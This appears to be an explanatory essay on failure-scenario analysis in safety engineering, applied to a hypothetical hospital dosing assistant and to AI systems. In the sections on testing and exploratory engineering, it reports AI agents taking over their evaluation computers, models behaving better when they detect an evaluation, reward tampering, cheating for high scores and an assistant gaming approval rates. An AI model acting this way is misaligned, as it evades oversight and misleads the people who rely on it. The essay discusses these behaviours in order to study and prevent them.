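# Imagining how an AI system could fail before it is tested: failure scenarios in safety engineering

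## Hazards, failures and failure scenarios

Failure scenario analysis means writing down, step by step, how a system could cause harm. Safety engineers do this for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, often before the system exists. They use the results to change a design, choose what to test, and argue that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to systems built around artificial intelligence (AI), but some of the methods' assumptions fit those systems badly.

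In 1949, the US military published MIL-P-1629, a guideline for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through a system part by part and work out how each can fail. Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, trace the fault tree, a diagram that works back from one unwanted event to its causes, to a 1962 study of missile launch control at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Boeing engineers then used it on the Minuteman missile. The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each flow in a plant were larger, smaller or late. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) presented early identification of hazards as a main benefit of a formal safety programme. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most safety tools are 50 to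 70 years old, and objects that they focus on broken parts. Her own version of system safety treats safety as a control problem, in which the aim is to keep the system out of dangerous states whether or not anything in it has broken.

### The basic terms

An analysis starts with a list of losses. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of private data or a failed mission. The list includes only outcomes, so a cause such as "brake failure" does not belong on it.

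A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power station to show why engineers distinguish hazards from losses. People may die if radioactive material escapes, a town lies nearby and the wind blows towards it. The escape is the hazard because the designers can control it, whereas they cannot control the wind and may not control where the town is. If the wind blows out to sea, there is a hazard but no loss. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent altogether. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly.

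Others use "hazard" more loosely. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard amended in 2023 according to GlobalSpec, defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to a "mishap". That seems broad enough to include a leaking hose, which Leveson and Thomas would call a cause. Their narrower usage has a practical advantage, since it keeps the list of hazards to about seven to ten without limiting the search for causes.

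A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function can stop doing what it should. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) show why the mode matters, using the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures, the amplifier fails "open", which means it stops working but the other continues. Another 5% are short circuits, which disable the whole system. The last 5% cover 28 rarer modes, which the manual cautiously assumes also disable the system. If an engineer assumes that any amplifier failure disables the system, the calculated probability of system failure is 2 in 1,000, but counting only the short circuits and rarer modes reduces it to 2 in 10,000.

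A failure scenario is a causal story that runs from some condition or event, through the system, to a loss. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at a certain operating pressure, and fragments injure someone. This scenario contains more information than the failure mode "tank ruptures" because it shows the steps at which an engineer could intervene, such as by keeping the moisture out, making the wall thicker, fitting a relief valve, or moving the walkway away from the tank.

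Those remedies include safeguards and redesigns. A safeguard, such as the relief valve, prevents, detects or limits a failure without changing the basic design. A redesign changes the system's architecture, training, authority or purpose. The Department of Defense standard ranks remedies from most to least effective: choosing a design without the hazard, altering the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. For the two most severe classes of harm, the standard advises against relying on the last group alone.

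### A dosing assistant

An invented example will let us compare methods. A hospital installs an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. After a doctor chooses a drug, the model reads the patient's record and proposes a dose. A pharmacist approves or rejects the proposal, and a nurse gives the approved dose.

The assistant has four technical parts: the patient record, which holds numbers and free-text notes; the language model and the hospital's written instructions to it; the screen that shows the pharmacist the proposal; and the order list the nurse works from. The pharmacist and the nurse use the assistant, and the patient is affected by it without using it.

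The two losses the hospital wants to avoid are harm to a patient from a wrong dose and harm from a delay in treatment. The corresponding hazards are an open order for a dose outside the patient's safe range, and a patient who is due a dose but has no approved order. Reducing one hazard can increase the other. If the pharmacist has to check every proposal twice, fewer wrong doses get through but more patients wait.

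### Losses in which no part fails

A system can do harm even when nothing in it has broken. The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose last moments Thomas (2024) describes in a set of teaching slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. The spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the sensors in the footpads, by an amount within their specification, and they sent a brief signal to the computer, as designed. The computer registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as its specification required at touchdown. The lander was still about 40 metres up, according to Leveson and Thomas, and it hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

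The engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce false signals, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that point, and that the programmers started it early to even out the load on the processor, which was a sensible decision on its own.

The people who wrote the lander's requirements could be said to have failed, and Leveson and Thomas would agree, since they blame flaws in the engineering process. But checking each part in turn for ways it might break offers no obvious way to find a sentence missing from the requirements. According to Thomas, the lander's safety assessment relied on such failure-based methods and overlooked the gap. He and Leveson teach a rival method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback.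 Their general verdict on the older methods therefore needs independent support, though the sequence of events on the lander does not depend on it.

A less serious case occurred on car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

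Suppose a nurse uses the dosing assistant for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds. The nurse reads 44 off a scale that shows pounds and types it into a field that accepts a number without a unit. The model treats the number as kilograms and calculates the correct dose for a 44-kilogram patient. The pharmacist's screen shows the drug and the dose but not the weight, and the dose looks ordinary for a teenager. The nurse on the next shift measures it out exactly, and the child gets 2.2 times the proper dose. A technician who inspected the record, the model, the screen and the order list would find no fault in any of them.

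### Plausible and probable

A scenario is plausible if each causal step in it is possible under conditions that the analyst can state. It is probable if the whole chain is likely to occur over some period of use. A plausible scenario can be very improbable even if it has only a few steps. For example, if a scenario has five steps and each has a one in ten chance of following from the last, no single step would be surprising, but the whole chain would occur only once in 100,000 attempts.

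The pounds-and-kilograms scenario requires three conditions: the weight field stores no unit, at least one scale in the hospital shows pounds, and the pharmacist's screen doesn't show the weight. Someone could check all three in an afternoon without any statistics. If any of them is false, the failure can't happen as described. A scenario in which the assistant injects the drug itself is impossible because the model isn't connected to a pump.

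The Department of Defense standard makes the same distinction in its probability scale, though it does not define "plausible". The scale descends from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level below that, "eliminated", for mishaps that can no longer happen. A catastrophic mishap at the "improbable" level still counts as a medium risk. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a mishap to "eliminated". For example, a poster telling staff to check their units makes the overdose rarer, but a hospital can remove the cause by fitting every ward with scales that read only in kilograms and using a record that accepts weights only from those scales.

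One reason to assess plausibility before estimating the odds is that the odds depend on how widely people use the system. The standard describes the same probability level as "unlikely, but possible" for a single item and as something to expect across a whole fleet. If one in 100,000 of the assistant's proposals is dangerous and a hospital asks for 500 proposals a day, that hospital will see a dangerous one about every 200 days. Forty such hospitals together will see one about every five days.

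The probability of a failure is also hard to estimate before a system exists. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas also argue that failure probabilities only make sense for events that vary at random, such as wear in metal, and not for software or human decisions. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, someone early in the Apollo programme estimated the chance of bringing astronauts back safely from the moon, and the result was so low that NASA largely gave up such calculations until the Challenger accident in 1986.

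Multiplying small probabilities is safe only when the steps are independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about backup valves of identical make, since one manufacturing defect can disable them all. Similarly, if the pharmacist and the nurse both rely on the same wrong weight in the same record, their reviews of the model's output are closer to one check than to two independent ones.

Probability is still useful for choosing which scenarios to address first. Almost any large system has more plausible scenarios than a team can deal with, and it is reasonable to rank them by likelihood and severity together. The problem arises when a team leaves a scenario off the list because it guesses that the scenario is unlikely. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that even a fault tree contains only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

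### Searching forward and backward

Analysts can search for scenarios forward, from a cause to its effects, as in FMEA, or backward, from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes, as in a fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare the backward search to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime.

An analyst working forward from a failure to its consequences might suppose that the laboratory's results reach the patient record six hours late. The model uses yesterday's kidney test and proposes a full dose of a drug that the kidneys must clear. The pharmacist sees the same old result and approves the dose. If the patient's kidneys have worsened overnight, the drug builds up in the blood. The analyst discovers the overdose by tracing the effects of the late result, without having had it in mind at the start.

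Working backward, the analyst starts with a child who has received too much of a drug. Either the nurse gave more than the order said, or the order itself was wrong. If the order was wrong, the model proposed too much and the pharmacist did not catch it. The model might have proposed too much because it used the wrong weight, and the pharmacist might have missed the error because the screen does not show the weight. The analyst thus arrives at a combination of a weight with no unit and a screen that does not display it, either of which might look harmless alone.

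A forward search takes a lot of work when it has to cover combinations of failures. The NASA manual works through a fuel system with four valves, each of which can stick open or closed. That gives eight single failures to examine and 24 pairs of failures in different valves. With a hundred such valves, there would be 200 single failures and 19,800 pairs. A backward search avoids most of this work because the analyst follows only the branches that lead to a chosen outcome. For the Minuteman missile, three fault trees, one for each unwanted event, were enough to give an overview of the whole system. But a backward search never finds an outcome that nobody thought to start from. Stamatelatos and colleagues conclude that finding a complete set of accident sequences generally requires both kinds of search.

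### What is different about AI

Ordinary software had already strained the older methods. Leveson points out that a program does not wear out; it does what its developers intended, and that proves unsafe where people use it. With ordinary software, an analyst can look for the intention in a requirements document. The developers of a learning system choose the data and the training procedure, but training determines the detailed behaviour. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the real specification of such a component, and an incomplete one, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs outside the data, safety depends on the assumption that similar cases will get similar answers. One image classifier turned out to tell bears from dogs by the snow in the background. To list that failure mode in advance,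 an analyst would have had to guess that the classifier might rely on snow.

The inputs are also open-ended. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients, an example of what engineers call distribution shift. The dosing assistant reads free-text notes, where a doctor may have written down a dose that the patient's sister takes. The National Academies caution that detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs are never perfect, because a trained network learns only the features that its training task required.

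People are also part of the system, and Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that no choice about the model alone can make an AI system safe. His example is software that predicts crime. Police make more arrests in the districts they already watch closely, the arrests become new training data, and the bias grows, whatever fairness measure the developers applied to the model. Similarly, if the hospital later retrains its assistant on approved doses, every error that a pharmacist let through will be treated as a correct dose. The pharmacist's job has also changed from working out doses to watching a machine do it. Leveson expects AI to worsen the errors that come with this kind of supervision, when people do the wrong thing because they are confused about what state the system is in.

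It is harder to anticipate how a general-purpose model could fail than how a valve or an image classifier could. A valve has one job, described in its data sheet, but the same language model may propose doses in a hospital, draft letters for an insurer and write code for a bank. Its developer cannot list the losses for all of these uses, while the hospital can list its own losses but knows little about the training. Such models also acquire abilities that nobody set out to build, such as translation, because they pick them up while learning to predict text. Suppose a pharmacist pastes in a discharge letter in Polish, asks the assistant what the patient was taking, and uses the answer it gives in fluent English. The hospital has no failure scenarios for a mistranslated drug name because it never listed translation among the assistant's uses.

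## Whether to imagine failures before simulating and testing

For most systems, a short analysis of possible failures seems worth the time before simulation or testing. Running the system can also reveal failures without any analysis. The hospital, for example, might have found the translation problem by letting its pharmacists try the assistant until someone pasted in a foreign letter, perhaps within a month. Safety engineers generally argue that a trial run misses too much and can itself hurt people. Some people who study AI reply that nobody can say much about a trained model until it exists. One popular argument for early analysis, that late changes cost far more than early ones, has weaker support than engineers tend to assume.

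### What a test leaves out

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 1,000 old patient records, and its doses always match the ones pharmacists work out by hand. If every weight in the archive is in kilograms, the testers still don't know what happens when a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, as 44. They wouldn't find out from another 10,000 records in the same archive. They could find out from a single record with the weight in pounds, provided they also had the child's true weight to compare it with, but somebody has to think of that mistake before adding the record.

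Volkswagen deliberately exploited this kind of gap between testing and ordinary use. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* recounts that the company programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. The laboratory readings were accurate but did not measure emissions in ordinary driving.

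Tests of a model on its own also leave out the organisation around it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies hazard analysis to a coding agent at a generic AI company, using only public materials. It finds that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control action useless. For instance, staff with the authority to stop an agent might do so an hour after the damage is done. An analysis of a generic company can't establish that any real company has this problem, but it gives a real company something to check that no benchmark of the agent's coding would have identified.

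### Failures too rare to see

Even a well-chosen test can miss a failure that happens rarely. Let p be the chance that any one proposal from the assistant is dangerous, and suppose that n independent proposals all turn out to be safe. The chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, the run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

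(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The 1,000 clean records are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. At 500 proposals a day, that would be three dangerous doses every two days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, the hospital needs about 60,000 clean trials, or 120 days' worth of proposals, with somebody checking every one. If a single failure occurs, it needs about 95,000 trials in total. A rate of 1 in 20,000 still means about nine dangerous proposals a year in this one hospital.

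The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that an AI system can have problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. A test of 1,000 cases has a 95% chance of missing a fault that affects 1 proposal in 20,000.

For self-driving cars the numbers are much larger. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, going day and night at 25 miles an hour. Real cars will have fatal crashes, and it takes more driving to measure how often they happen. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%,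 the company would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

Some engineers thought this too pessimistic. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags will still save people whoever is driving. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. In the same discussion, Martyn Thomas (2016) added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do.

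Bishop has a point, and Kalra and Paddock accept that a few million miles could be enough to establish the rates of crashes and injuries. But his shortcut depends on an assumption about how crashes lead to deaths, which a count of crashes can't confirm. The hospital could take the same shortcut by counting proposals outside the safe range rather than injured patients. It would need far fewer cases, but the shortcut would work only if the pharmacist and the nurse kept catching the usual share of bad proposals. In the pounds scenario they catch none. So a team that wants to count warning signs instead of injuries first has to think about how one leads to the other.

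A list of imagined failures puts no upper bound on p, but the hospital can use the list to remove a cause, as the kilogram-only scales would. It then no longer needs thousands of trials to find out how often that cause operates.

### Tests that do harm

Grazebrook (2016), an Airbus engineer in the same mailing-list discussion, asked whether realistic road tests don't put the public at as much risk as a gradual, well-monitored release. He was arguing for gradual release, but the risk to the public is also a reason to think about failures before the first road test, since other drivers did not agree to take part.

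Monitoring helps only if someone can step in before the damage is done. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) mentions the automated trading programs that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012. Such programs make millions of decisions a day, far too many for a person to review.

AI companies usually test new models on isolated computers, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Before such a test, a company has to ask what the agents could reach if the isolation failed.

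Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) argues that companies will ask "what could go wrong if we let it run" once the law makes them pay for the damage. The article scorns guardrails on the grounds that a program built to get around obstacles will treat a guardrail as another obstacle. It recommends removing abilities, such as logging in to websites with passwords or making payments. This may be too dismissive of guardrails, since withholding a password is also an external limit. But it is a stronger limit than telling an agent not to use a password it has, because the agent would have to find another way in rather than just ignore an instruction. A developer can see this difference before running the agent.

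### Behaviour that changes after the test

A system can also pass a fair test and behave differently later. In *Development phase unpredictable*, Yudkowsky discusses properties of a mature AI system that people may be unable to predict while designing, teaching or testing it. His example is a problem he calls Unforeseen Maximums, in which the designers write down a formal goal and think of some ways to achieve it. A more advanced system can search a much wider range of strategies, and the highest-scoring strategy may be one the designers never considered.

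Suppose the assistant's supplier trains it to maximise the share of proposals that pharmacists approve unchanged. An early version can raise that share only by proposing better doses. A stronger version might also learn to add a confident paragraph of explanation, because pharmacists rarely question a dose that comes with one. Neither testing the early version nor examining its internal workings would reveal this problem, because the early version has not yet learned to do this.

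Yudkowsky's case for "foreseeable difficulties", a policy of looking for such problems in theory before they appear, rests largely on the possibility that some failures appear only above a certain level of ability. If so, people who rely on observation will first meet them when the system is already powerful. However, if nobody can predict a property during development, writing scenarios during development won't predict it either. An analyst can still often foresee the type of failure. The supplier can notice that an approved dose isn't always a correct dose, and choose a different training target, without knowing which trick a stronger model would find.

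Cold Takes raises a more troubling possibility, that a system behaves well because it is being tested. The essay compares this to Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed clean until an investigation found an unusually sophisticated doping operation. If developers observe fewer lies after changing a model's training, the model may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. Some experimental evidence supports the general worry. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* reports that in experiments by the AI company Anthropic, models behaved less harmfully when they described a scenario as an evaluation than when they took it for real use. The article cautions that these were simulations, not evidence of routine conduct.

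A system's behaviour can change even if the system conceals nothing. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more capable systems to work in settings increasingly unlike their training, where they may fail to apply the values they learned. Better tests can reduce this problem by covering more settings, but they can't cover all of them. Regulators could measure a Volkswagen's emissions by driving it on a real road, but, as Cold Takes points out, nobody should test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to take power from people.

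### The cost of late changes

Engineers often argue that early analysis saves money. A mistake in the requirements spreads into the design, code, tests and manuals, so finding it late means more work to redo. The usual figures go back to Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), and some later ones are very large. At a series of workshops, participants reported that fixing a defect in a large project after delivery cost 137 times as much as fixing it early at Toshiba, and 117 times as much at IBM.

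Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, looked for the data behind this belief. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They found nine sources of evidence from real projects, several of them decades old, and often could not get the raw numbers. Even so, when they asked professional programmers about 11 supposed laws of software engineering, the one about the cost of late fixes to requirements got the strongest agreement, though only 16 people rated it.

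They then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. In the great majority of their results, issues did not take significantly longer to resolve when teams left them until a later phase. They suggest that the effect may have been real in the era of punched cards and faded as programming tools improved.

All 171 projects in the study used the Team Software Process, a development method from the organisation that employed two of the four authors. Menzies and colleagues say that it mostly gives teams a better way to log their work, but teams that keep such careful records may not be typical. The study also sets a high bar by counting the effect as present only if resolving an issue in a late phase takes more effort than all the earlier phases combined. One of the older cases they review suggests another explanation. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, the cost of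 changes rose only slowly, and Boehm credited a process that dealt with architectural risks early. If he was right, late changes cost little on that project because the team had done its analysis first.

Still, multiplying the expected savings by 100 is not a sound way to justify a hazard analysis of ordinary software. Adding the patient's weight to the pharmacist's screen probably takes a programmer about as long in September as in March. Other changes may well get harder with time, such as retraining a large model or withdrawing the assistant from 40 hospitals that have reorganised their wards around it. Menzies and colleagues did not measure either kind of change. They also did not measure what happens to patients between March and September, which matters more for a medical system than the programmer's time.

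### Exploratory engineering

Muehlhauser and Hibbard go further than most safety engineers and argue that testing and formal methods, which are mathematical ways of checking a system against its specification, "lack foresight" because engineers can apply them only to particular systems that already exist. They propose complementing these methods with "exploratory engineering", in which researchers work out how whole classes of future systems would behave from the mathematical form of a design.

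They take the term from Eric Drexler, who used it for studies of what physical law allows, regardless of what present tools can build. Richard Feynman similarly argued in 1959 that the laws of physics allow someone to write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone worked out how to build them.

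The main AI example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI assigns a weight to every computable universe it might be in, with more weight on simpler ones. It revises those weights as observations come in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI in full, but mathematicians can prove things about it and about simpler versions that a computer could run in principle.

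In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of agent along these lines would take direct control of their inputs. The agent chooses whatever brings the most reward, and the reward arrives as a signal. If the agent can take over the channel and hold the signal at its maximum, no amount of useful work will bring it more reward. Daniel Dewey reached the related conclusion that an agent that depends on human users for its rewards will try to replace those users with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably.

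Hibbard then showed in 2012 that a different design avoids the first problem if the agent has some prior knowledge of its environment and uses a utility function, which scores outcomes, instead of a reward signal. The designers must also define that function over the agent's internal model of the world, so that tampering with the input no longer counts as success. In this case, researchers found a failure scenario and a redesign that prevents it before anyone had built the system.

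How useful this is depends on how closely real systems resemble the mathematical ones. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that some experts see no path from AIXI to human-level AI, and the approximation they mention could play Pac-Man and other simple games. Language models came out of a different line of work. Even so, Christiano argues that present training methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. This behaviour clearly resembles the 2011 result, but calling that result a successful prediction would be generous, since the theorem did not specify when the behaviour would appear or in which systems.

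Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the idea of defining a system's behaviour by equations before anyone builds it. He does not expect mathematics to be enough, so he also proposes simulating a design to discover what it would do. Usually, an exploratory engineer derives a failure first and may later test for it. Designers who simulate as Hibbard proposes can instead start without a failure in mind and get their scenarios from the results.

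Hibbard would want this because he expects later AI systems to learn models of the world too complex for anyone to understand, so nobody could work out on paper everything such a system will do. Engineers could write detailed safeguards into Google's early self-driving car, such as waiting for a cyclist on the right before turning, because people had designed most of the car's model of its surroundings. But Hibbard also discusses the problem of a system under test acting in the real world, so even a team that simulates first has at least one failure scenario to consider in advance.

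### The case for testing first

Hibbard's difficulty already applies to present systems. An engineer can study the drawings of a valve before anyone makes it, but before a language model is trained, an analyst has only its architecture, data and training procedure, and can learn little from these about how it will handle a note about a patient's sister. Even after training, developers who look inside the model find mostly numbers. According to Cold Takes, nobody can look inside the chess program AlphaZero and find an idea such as "control the center of the board". On this view, time spent analysing an untrained model would be better spent training a small one and watching what it does.

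That is a good reason not to spend long guessing at the internals, but a weaker reason to skip the analysis, because the model is only one part of the system. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after a book by Nancy Leveson, starts with a diagram of an AI agent, its user, the teams that develop and monitor it, company leadership and the wider society. For each of these, the analyst asks how it gets and understands information, how it decides and how it acts. For example, a company that deploys an agent watches it through logs, so if the logs are false, the company won't know what the agent is doing. An analyst can find this weakness without knowing anything about the agent's internals, and the same is true of the pounds-and-kilograms scenario. But the scenario with the note about the sister depends on what the model learned, so the hospital has to run the model to find out.

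A different complaint is that imagined failures may have no basis in fact. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, questions numerical estimates of the chance that AI will bring catastrophe. It argues that people should examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind each one, and that new risks will probably look more like old ones than is generally acknowledged. Its two writers have spent much of their careers on environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI. Their criticism is fair when a scenario jumps from "very intelligent" to "disaster", but it doesn't apply to a scenario with checkable steps, such as the one about pounds and kilograms.

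But experts' expectations are often wrong even when they have checked the steps, and only experiments expose the error. Menzies and colleagues' own results contradicted a belief that engineers had held for decades. They also cite a review that found 146 medical practices reversed by later trials within ten years.

AI research has an example too, though people dispute what it means. Much of the theory about AI risk concerns systems that consistently pursue a wrong goal. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave models the same problems many times and checked whether the wrong answers were consistent, which would point to a systematic fault, or scattered, which would suggest what the researchers call a "hot mess". The errors became more scattered as tasks got harder, and the researchers predicted that future AI would be more likely to cause industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong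 goal.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion, because the method requires a known right answer, such as a benchmark label, and the failures that worry organisations often happen in open-ended work where no such label exists. That objection seems right, but the result is still useful to someone writing scenarios, since it suggests giving more room to erratic errors. A hospital that has planned only for an assistant that always overdoses children should also consider one that proposes a different dose each time a pharmacist asks, which would be harder to notice as a pattern.

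### Safety engineering and unsolved science

Long (2026) raises a different doubt in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, published in November. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, agrees with safety engineers that assurance should begin at the start of development. But he argues that anyone who tries to apply their methods to a highly capable AI system faces scientific questions that nobody has answered. He argues that these are the questions of agent foundations, a mostly theoretical field that studies how agents form goals, reason and make decisions.

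In the first steps of an assurance exercise, as Long describes them, the engineer draws a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts that the designer controls, and treats everything else as its environment. The engineer then states the conditions in which the system has to be safe, normally considering its intended use rather than attacks on it. These steps are fairly easy for the dosing assistant, because the hospital can list its parts and its users. It is harder to draw a boundary around an agent that can write software, use other people's computers and persuade staff. *Engineering a Safer World* also observes that AI can act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. An engineer who assumes a passive system and a well-meaning user would leave those actions out of the analysis.

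*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives Long some support. It reviews each stage of risk management for the most capable general-purpose models and reports that there is no stable scientific consensus and that safety practices often fit badly with established frameworks.

Long's argument does not favour testing first, though. A developer who relies on a test that found no failures in a very capable system needs a reason to think the system will behave the same way in other settings, and that reason has to come from the same unfinished science. Both methods leave gaps for such systems, but the developer can at least record which step of the safety argument is unsupported and avoid giving the system the kind of authority that would make that step matter.

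### Choosing an order

Analysis should come first when a failure could do irreversible harm. A patient may not recover from an overdose, so the hospital should work out how one could happen before the assistant proposes a dose for a real person. Car makers can rely more on tests because, as Cold Takes describes, most serious faults show up in crash tests or on quiet roads, and the worst outcome tends to be a handful of accidents followed by a recall. They should still give some thought to possible failures before the first drive on a public road.

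The time, equipment and risk a test involves also matter. The hospital could run the assistant on 10,000 stored records overnight with no risk to patients, so six meetings about what might happen would be excessive. If a test takes 100 cars and 12 years, or might damage other people's computers, the team should know exactly which scenarios the test is meant to examine. Roughly comparing the cost of another week of analysis with the expected loss it might prevent will usually show whether that week is worthwhile.

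The choice also depends on how well people understand the design. Kalra and Paddock contrast self-driving cars with curtain air bags, which are simple enough, and work in conditions understood well enough, for engineers to recreate the important conditions in a laboratory. Engineers can use analysis to identify almost everything they need to test in such a design. For a newly trained model, early experiments on stored data may produce better scenarios than a group of experts would, and the hospital should run those experiments as soon as they are safe.

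These conditions can conflict. The dosing assistant can do permanent harm, which favours analysis, but it also contains a model that nobody fully understands, which favours experiments. The hospital can alternate between the two. It might spend two days tracing how a wrong dose could reach a patient, discover the problems with the scales and the missing weight on the screen, and fix both. It might then run the assistant on stored records, including some with awkward free-text notes, and find that the model sometimes picks up a relative's dose. Nobody had listed that failure, so the team asks what else in the notes could mislead the model, such as an old prescription or a dose the patient refused. Each answer becomes a case for the next round of tests.

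After that, the assistant could run silently for 120 days while pharmacists continue to work out doses themselves. The hospital would get its 60,000 comparisons under realistic conditions without any of the assistant's proposals reaching a patient. It would also learn what pharmacists ask for, including translations.

Pachocki recommends something similar for far more capable systems. According to The Indian Express, he wants developers to "iteratively" build up safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* likewise recommends pairing tests of models with hazard analysis of the systems around them. Neither source offers a controlled comparison showing that alternation prevents more harm than a fixed order. The practical reason to alternate is that the two kinds of work go out of date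 at different rates. If the supplier replaces the language model, the hospital can no longer rely on its 60,000 clean trials of the old one, but the new scales will still read in kilograms.

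## Where standards, laws and AI developers place the step

The hospital in the example can choose its own order of analysis and testing, but makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have less freedom. Regulators and industry standards bodies expect them to describe possible failures while they can still change the design. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach, but its main duties of this kind do not apply yet. Companies that build the most capable AI models face looser rules. Their published safety policies give more detail on how they test a model's capabilities than on how they come up with ways it could fail.

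### Aircraft

Aircraft designers begin with functions rather than parts. In a functional hazard assessment, a team lists what the aircraft has to do and asks what would happen if it failed to do each thing or did it at the wrong time. Thrust reversers, for example, slow an aircraft on the runway by directing engine thrust forwards, and opening them in flight would be very dangerous. The team can identify this hazard before anyone has designed the reversers.

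The industry guideline ARP4761A, which the engineering body SAE International published in December 2023, ties each round of analysis to a stage of design. The team assesses the whole aircraft while engineers write its requirements, then assesses each system as they assign functions to the systems. While engineers are still developing the architecture, the team checks whether it could meet the safety targets, often with fault trees. A final assessment covers the design as implemented.

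The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts these methods as a way to meet its safety rules. Under its *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), the team uses the first assessment to put each failure into one of five classes according to its effects, and the class limits how often the failure may happen. A "major" failure, which might injure passengers or make the crew's work much harder, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, is about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which usually destroys the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion hours and must not result from any single failure.

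Designers also have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen.

Testing alone cannot practically show that a design meets the strictest limit. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about a thousand years to reach that total. The FAA expects manufacturers to show compliance by analysis and to use ground, flight or simulator tests where they need to confirm what a failure does. It adds that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in.

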